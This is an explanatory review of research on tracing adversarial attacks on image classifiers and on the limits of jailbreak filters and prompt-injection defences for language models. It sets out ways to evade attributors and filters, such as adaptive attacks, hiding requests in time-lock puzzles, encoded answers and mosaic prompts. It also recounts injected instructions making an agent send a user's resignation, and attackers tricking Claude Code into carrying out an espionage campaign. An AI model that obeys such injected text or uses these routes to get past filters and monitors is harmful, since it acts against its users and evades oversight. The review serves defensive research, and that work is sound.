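The patch attack has no budget, and the other four attacks each had four, which gives 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 classes. The attributor therefore had to predict the budget as well as the algorithm. It was trained on about 124,000 successful attacks and tested on about 52,000 others, made from different pictures.

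A defender normally has only the attacked picture, not the original, and so can't subtract one from the other to get the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele estimated it in three steps:

1. Compress the attacked picture as a JPEG and decompress it. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, and much of the perturbation goes with it.
2. Treat the result as a guess at the original picture.
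3. Subtract this guess from the attacked picture. The remainder is the estimated perturbation, which they call a fingerprint.

Suppose the attacker raised a pixel's brightness from 120 to 124. If the pixel's brightness is 121 in the JPEG version, the estimated change is 3, but the true change is 4. They also tried compressed sensing, which reconstructs a picture from a random sample of its pixels.

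| Input to the attributor | Accuracy, 17 classes | Accuracy, 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| JPEG-based estimate | 85.1% | 72.1% |
| Estimate from compressed sensing | 55.4% | not tested |
| Attacked picture alone | 54.8% | not tested |
| Random guessing | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The last column includes four more ℓ2 budgets for PGD, from 0.1 to 0.4. With the JPEG estimate, the attributor confused most of the ℓ2 budgets with one another. JPEG discards some of the picture's own detail along with the perturbation, and that detail ends up in the estimate, where it probably hides the smallest perturbations.

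That drop may matter little in practice. An ℓ2 change of 0.4 spread over a typical ImageNet picture averages about a quarter of one brightness step. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of it away, unless the attack concentrated the change in a few pixels.

The 99.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because some classes are easy to separate once the perturbation is known. FGSM changes nearly every number by exactly the budget, so anyone can read the budget off the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele checked for two less interesting explanations. The attacks didn't fall into obvious groups by picture quality, and PGD and Square tended to produce the same wrong labels, so the labels don't show which algorithm was used.

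### Settings are harder to identify

Goebel and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures with FGSM and PGD, using two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. For each network, the training data included FGSM with two step sizes, and PGD with each combination of two step sizes and two numbers of steps. The resulting 12 kinds of attack, six per network, and the unaltered pictures made 13 classes. An attributor that took the pictures directly as input identified the right class 92.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

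This makes it unlikely that Nicholson and Emanuele's 55% is a limit on what can be learned from an attacked picture. The results of their four training runs on attacked pictures also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the 55% may reflect a problem with the training.

Goebel and colleagues also tried preprocessing the pictures, either with a filter that brings out sharp local differences or by counting how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. Counting pairs was best at separating attacked pictures from unaltered ones, though it classified about 6% of the unaltered ones as attacked. It was worse at identifying which network an attack targeted, and misclassified 75% of the weakest attacks on VGG16 as attacks on ResNet50.

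The attributor then had to estimate attack settings, including intermediate values missing from its training data. For FGSM step sizes of 1, 2 and 3, the typical error was about 0.5, better than the 0.82 from always answering 2. For PGD step counts of 8, 12 and 16, the three methods had typical errors of 3.4 to 4.2. If the three counts were equally common in the test, always answering 12 would have given an error of 3.3, so the attributor learned nothing useful about intermediate step counts.

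Dotter and colleagues found a similar pattern on smaller pictures. They used FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest boundary between labels) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (which searches for a small change that fools the network). They ran each attack on three networks with three settings, and their attributor received only the attacked pictures. Random guessing would be right a third of the time in every row below.

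| What the attributor had to name | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 50% to 78% | 66% to 100% |
| Network used for the attack | 50% to 83% | 84% to 100% |
| Settings of DeepFool | 28% to 36% | 49% to 100% |
| Settings of FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget | 67% to 70% | 32% |

The 32% score is odd. The budgets were 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, and the background of a handwritten digit is almost exactly 0, so FGSM should set many background pixels to the budget value. A person could identify the budget from one of those pixels. The score therefore probably reflects a failure in training rather than a lack of clues. These experiments provide only weak evidence either that attribution is impossible or that it would work against a careful opponent.

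### Recovering the perturbation

A better estimate of the perturbation should help with every kind of attribution. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the original picture from the attacked one. Subtracting its output from the attacked picture gives the estimated perturbation.

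Training the denoiser to match the original pixels isn't enough. An attack works through a precise pattern of tiny changes, and a restored picture can be very close to the original and still fool the network. Gong and colleagues therefore also trained for two effects on the labels, and used both to measure success:

- The restored picture should get the same label as the original. It did so 85.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for a denoiser trained only on pixels.
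- The estimated perturbation, added to the original picture, should cause the same mistake as the real one. It did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 72.0%.

The pixel-only denoiser was closer to the original in ordinary distance, although it did worse on both measures.

Another approach is to attack the picture again until the network returns to the correct label. In a separate test, this usually undid the attack but revealed little about what the attack was. It restored the label 83% to nearly 100% of the time, but the resulting perturbation caused the original mistake only 5% to 7% of the time.

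The denoiser also worked on some attacks that weren't in its training data. For AutoAttack, the estimated perturbation caused the same mistake as the real one 88% of the time. This fell to only 37.5% for an attack whose perturbation is measured by how far brightness has to move across the picture.

Gong and colleagues also showed how a defender might match a new attack to a library of known ones. The defender estimates the new attack's perturbation, runs each known attack on the restored picture, and looks for the most similar result. In their example, the new attack was PGD computed on AlexNet, a network that wasn't in the library. The best match was PGD on VGG19, which is sensible because VGG19 has the most similar design. But the method always returns the closest entry, so it needs a threshold for reporting no match.

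### Inferring the attacker's model

Knowing which network an attacker used is most informative when the network isn't the defender's own. If the defender can tell from a picture which substitute network the attacker used to prepare it, this may narrow down what the attacker had access to.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tested this with 135 networks. The networks covered every combination of five architectures and three options for each of the following:

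- kernel size, the width of the small window that a convolutional network moves across the picture;
- activation function, such as the ReLU;
- sparsity, the share of weights set to zero.

The table gives the average accuracy in naming these three properties for one architecture on CIFAR-10. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Attack | From the attacked picture | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
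|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ (many gradient steps) | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| NES (estimates the gradient from queries) | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Square, ℓ∞ (random search) | 39% | 44% | 44% |

Gradient attacks reveal the most about the model because they are computed from the network's internals. The Square attack doesn't use the gradient, so even the exact perturbation reveals little about the model. Attacks on robust networks were also harder to trace. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because such networks have weaker gradients.

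The test attacks used the same networks as the training attacks, but new pictures. The attributor may therefore have learned partly to recognise individual networks, which would be less useful against an attacker who used an unfamiliar network. Accuracy fell when the type of attack was new. Training on several types helped, except with the Square attack.

Yao and colleagues noticed that attacks that transfer easily between two networks are hard to trace to either one, because the networks' gradients are similar. This makes tracing hard where it would be most useful, against an attacker who relies on a substitute network and wants the attack to transfer.

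They also used the inferred properties for defence. A transferred attack reduced an unprotected network's accuracy to 0%. When the defender switched to a network that differed from the attacker's in all three properties, accuracy under the attack rose to 66.3%. But the attack stayed the same, and an attacker who expected the switch could compute the attack on several kinds of network at once.

### Tracing an attack to one copy of a model

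A seller who gives every customer a slightly different copy of a model has a more direct way to narrow down the suspects. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) considers a customer who develops an attack on their own copy and then uses it against another customer. The differences between copies are meant to prevent this, since an attack on one copy may fail on the others, but they could also serve as evidence. If a picture fools copy 17 and barely affects the other 99, the attacker probably had access to copy 17.

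Colluding customers can weaken this evidence. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) considers attackers who combine information from several copies. Pictures that fool all their copies are more likely to exploit weaknesses that every customer's copy shares, in which case the pictures don't show whose copies were used.

Other methods trace a leaked model instead of an attack. In federated learning, many clients train a model together, and any of them could leak it. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) describes a system that gives each client a secret key and a set of test inputs linked to that key. To investigate a suspected leaked model, the owner runs every client's test inputs through it and measures how often they decode to the right key. If the rate is 97% for one client and close to zero for the rest, that client's version leaked.

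*DeepTracer* (2025) tests a watermark for stolen models against thieves who know something about it. In one test, the thief built inputs just like the watermark's, gave them random labels and retrained the stolen model on them. The owner could still identify the model. But the owner must be able to query the suspect's copy, while the victim of an attack may have only a picture. Even a certain match identifies only the copy, which someone may have stolen from the customer who bought it.

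### Attackers who expect to be traced

Most of these experiments used known attacks on undefended networks, and the attackers made no attempt to hide. Nicholson and Emanuele say they didn't test adaptive attacks. An attributor is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows the attributor can look for a change that fools both it and the target. Dotter and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to identify the attacker's model.

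Gong and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the denoiser. Against this attacker, the restored picture got the original's label only 36.3% of the time, down from 85.7% in the main test, and the estimated perturbation caused the same mistake as the real one 57.1% of the time, down from 80.4%. The attacker had a fairly large perturbation budget, 20/255. This is the most direct evidence so far that attribution methods are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although the test measured the estimated perturbation and not the final attribution.

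An even simpler way to defeat the JPEG estimate may be to compress the attacked picture before sending it, at the quality the defender uses. Compressing a picture again with the same JPEG settings changes it very little, so subtracting the recompressed version should leave almost nothing. The first compression may also spoil the attack, but by 2017 researchers had built attacks that survive JPEG. Nobody in these studies tried compressing the picture first, so this is an inference from how JPEG works.

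Attackers can also evade attribution without knowing anything about the attributor. They can use random search, which reveals little about the model, as the results for Square suggest. They can also compute one attack on several models, which would probably mix the models' signatures.

An attacker might also try to frame someone else. An attributor outputs the name of a method or model, so a targeted attack could make it output a wrong name that the attacker chose. If investigators associate a particular modified tool with one group, another group could use that tool or imitate its signature. None of the experiments above tested this kind of false flag. A false flag would be worse for deterrence than a failure to identify anyone, because the wrong group would be punished.

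Research on attributing AI-generated images has gone further. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) presents a method that identifies with 98.9% accuracy which of 25 sources produced an image, and can reject images from unknown generators. *SPRINT* (2025) relies on a secret choice of pixels and tests its method against attackers who use the attributor's gradients, train a substitute attributor or apply ordinary edits to the image.

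Those accuracy figures don't carry over to adversarial examples, because a generator produces every pixel of its image, while an attacker adds a small change to an existing photograph. Yao and colleagues point out that the link between that change and the attacked model is also less direct. But *SPRINT*'s method of testing its attributor would suit adversarial examples well.

### From a tool to a person

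Correctly identifying the tool used in an attack may still leave many suspects. Goebel and colleagues list four software libraries that provide such attacks and that anyone can download. If 1,000 people might have carried out an attack and 400 of them use the same library with its default settings, identifying the library and settings leaves 400 suspects. An unusual private tool would narrow the search much more, but only if investigators had already linked it to someone.

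Clement Guitton and Elaine Korzak, cited by Dotter and colleagues, argued in 2013 that the sophistication of a cyberattack doesn't necessarily help to identify who did it. A capable group can choose a simple public tool because so many other people use it.

In ordinary investigations, the tool is one clue among several. Investigators may also have network logs, payment records or a motive, and a company that runs a model as a service can check which account sent the input. Attribution from the perturbation could usefully link several incidents or help rule out a suspect, but the deterrence argument depends on a much stronger claim.

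### Is there a theorem?

None of these studies proves a general limit on attribution. In 2022, Darshan Thaker, Paris Giampouras and René Vidal published a method for reverse engineering attacks, with a theorem that guarantees recovery under assumptions about the structure of the data and the attack.

Some limits follow from simple facts about probability. Suppose two equally likely attackers produce pictures whose distributions overlap by 90%. No attribution method can name the right attacker from one picture more than 55% of the time. If one of them sent 1,000 pictures and each gave an independent clue that was right 55% of the time, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. But if both attackers run the same public tool in the same way on the same kinds of pictures, the overlap is 100%, and more pictures don't help.

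Tramèr's theorem on detection also applies to attributors that can output "no attack", since these also work as detectors. Suppose such an attributor accepted ordinary pictures and recognised every harmful change within ε, including changes designed to fool it. Combined with an ordinary classifier, it would form a robust detector, and the theorem shows that this could be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2, though perhaps a very slow one. An attributor this reliable is therefore possible only if robust classification is. The theorem does not limit an attributor that only has to recognise attackers who don't try to fool it.

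Cryptography can rule out attribution on artificial tasks. In the public-key task of Gluch and colleagues, no efficient defender can tell the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. If two different attacks both had this property, no efficient attributor could tell them apart, because doing so would also distinguish at least one attack's inputs from ordinary ones. This follows from their result, but it provides no more evidence about photographs than the original task did.

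## Do the limits carry over to language models?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People attack these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get an answer the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and the model follows them when an innocent user asks it to read that document.

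*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch at MIT, describes jailbreaks as the equivalent of adversarial examples for language models. But most theorems about images rely on a perturbation budget, and text has no natural equivalent. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while replacing every word can preserve it. A question may also have many acceptable answers, which is why the proof by Gluch and colleagues that either an attack or a defence must exist covers only classification. Impossibility arguments for language models therefore need different assumptions.

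### Drawing out a rare behaviour

Safety training usually makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether a prompt can make it common again. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture:

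P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P gives the probability of each text the model might produce, P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight of the bad component before any prompt is α. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- Sentences drawn from P₋ are more likely under P₋ than under P₊. For each further sentence, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averages more than β.

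Under these assumptions, a prompt of about (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences can bring the model's average score below γ + ε.

In the proof, the prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so five sentences raise them from one in a billion to about 72 to 1. From then on, the model continues the text almost exactly as the bad component would.

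In this example, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. Generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same amount. Instructions that the developer places before the user's text can help more, because the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also count as evidence against P₋, so the attacker has to write more.

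Wolf and colleagues tested this on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they instead used a copy trained to show the unwanted trait. About three sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour, roughly as the formula predicted. They estimated that β was about five times as large after safety training as before. From this they conjecture that such training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

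The theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies only if the model has a component of fixed weight that keeps showing the behaviour from one sentence to the next. A non-zero probability of the behaviour isn't enough, although they describe the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability. For example, a model that is rude in one sentence out of a million, at random and regardless of the prompt, has no such component, and no prompt can make it ruder. How well real models fit this assumption is still an open question. The experiments tested agreeableness and views on immigration, which are quite different from the ability to give dangerous instructions.

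The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and no other protection. A developer can also limit prompt length, change the model's internal values while it runs, or check its answers with a separate program.

### Judging an answer by its meaning

Such a program, called a filter, can block prompts, answers or both. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge a text by its meaning.

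Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument concerns computer code. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't analyse, but it will then block many harmless ones.

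Encoded answers are hard to filter even when all texts are short. Suppose a model can give two allowed answers, A and B, and two forbidden ones, C and D. If the user has told the model to write A whenever it means C, the filter receives A but the user learns C. Any allowed answer could hide a forbidden one this way, so a filter without the code would have to block every answer to be safe.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. It also uses a very strict standard, which forbids any answer the user might be able to decode into something forbidden. The user normally has to explain the code in the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together might find it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such filters, but they argue that judging the instructions in a prompt leads back to the problem of analysing programs.

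A user can also request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't prevent this, because each piece is acceptable by itself. But the user must know how to combine the pieces. For example, a model that will write any letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret, because the user would have to know the secret already to request the right letters.

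Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than rely on better filters alone.

### Filters much weaker than the model

A filter adds cost and delay to every answer, so developers usually make it much smaller than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter can fail because of this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, they show how to construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that it obeys. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the harmless ones.

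The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that take little time to create but a long time to open, even with many processors. Some rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and newer ones on learning with errors. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the random choices used to generate an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so a filter that blocked these prompts would block harmless ones about equally often.

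The theorem applies only to filters far weaker than the model. According to Marinov and Fitzgerald, if the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem rules out filters that take well below t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, the filter would have to take well below a million steps. A filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model wouldn't be covered. Only steps that must happen one after another count, and a small network may need nearly as many of those per token as a large one. The required gap is probably more realistic when the model reasons at length before answering and the filter doesn't.

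If the model is actively helping the attacker and the two share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist.

Even in the basic version, the vulnerable model is one that Ball and colleagues designed to find and open the puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, including a badly behaved one. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters for models it can't inspect, but it is less relevant to a developer who controls both the filter and the model's training.

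Ball, Gluch and colleagues also tested two public filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts in the version of their paper published in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. The filters protected three models that other developers had altered to answer harmful questions. With Llama Guard checking both prompts and answers, 20% to 23% of the prompts got through, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 71% with ShieldGemma. These results show that the filters were weak, but they aren't evidence for the theorem. Llama Guard had 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models, so having less computing power than the model doesn't explain its failures.

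A filter could also rewrite every prompt, which might destroy anything hidden in the exact wording. Ball and colleagues prove that this defense also fails if the hidden pattern survives the kinds of rewriting the filter uses. They obtain such patterns from watermarks, which developers put into a model's text to identify it later. No known watermark survives all rewriting, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that changes prompts thoroughly enough.

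Ball and colleagues proved a theorem about filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem requires a measure of harm that the filter can't compute. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that if the filter could compute the measure, the measure itself would serve as the filter. The theorem therefore applies to answers whose harm becomes clear only later, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, and not to answers that a filter can recognise as harmful.

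Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Their theorems don't establish this, because they don't rule out that a filter somewhat weaker than the model is enough.

*Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), the opening slides of an MIT course by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, lists three ways to respond to an impossibility result: accept a weaker definition of security, assume a weaker attacker, or find new assumptions. Language model developers mostly do the first, by trying to make attacks rarer and less damaging.

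### Why prompt injection may be permanent

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection might never be fully eliminated. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

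Language models don't separate instructions from data, because both are tokens from which the model predicts the next one. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to assess a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve them. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can rephrase them.

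This is an expert's judgement based on how current models work, not a theorem. It also applies to the model, not necessarily to the whole system around it. If a program that summarises emails has no means of sending anything, a hidden instruction can't make it send a tax return to a stranger, though it could still make it produce a false summary. David C therefore recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. One rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is too high, he writes, a language model may be the wrong tool.

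Later that month, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent is especially exposed because it reads untrusted pages and can send emails or spend money.

Security specialists were still giving similar warnings in 2026:

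- In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.
- In August, OWASP again ranked it as the most serious risk to applications built on language models, as Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported. The small number of known incidents doesn't show that defences work, because attackers may not have tried very often, or victims may not have noticed.
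- In September, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training company SANS advised developers to treat instructions in a prompt as suggestions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that they recommend "default-deny" instead, which means blocking every action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

### How providers combine prevention and detection

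OpenAI's main method for defending Atlas resembles adversarial training. The company trained a language model to write prompt injections and gave it a simulator to test them in. After each test, the attacking model receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outside attackers don't have, and uses it to improve the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

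In one example, the attacking model wrote an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI released a newly trained agent after finding such attacks. The company gave no success rates from before and after the training, so it is hard to judge how much safer the agent became.

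In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers as filters on both the prompts and the answers of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reported that they reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Because they use roughly a quarter as much computation as the model itself, they are probably not weak enough for the theorem of Ball and colleagues to apply.

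Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them found a single method that worked on every level. In January 2026 the company described a version that needs less computation. It first examines the model's internal values and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. This version added about 1% to the computation and refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The theorem doesn't cover this design, because it applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals.

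Providers also look for attacks that get past these defences. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). David C recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several attempts and their early failures may reveal them. Defenders of image classifiers similarly watch for sequences of similar queries, and a patient attacker can try to avoid both kinds of monitoring in the same way.

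A provider can trace misuse through its account records as well as the prompts. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 rule-breaking networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. This shows that providers can find and remove some attackers, but not how many they miss or how many return with new accounts.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had tricked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into carrying out most of the campaign, partly by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless, much like the mosaic prompts of Glukhov and colleagues. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. By then, the attackers had broken into a few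 of their targets.

The attribution in that case relied on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. The method also works only if the attacker uses the provider's service. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer leaves the provider no records and has no account to ban.
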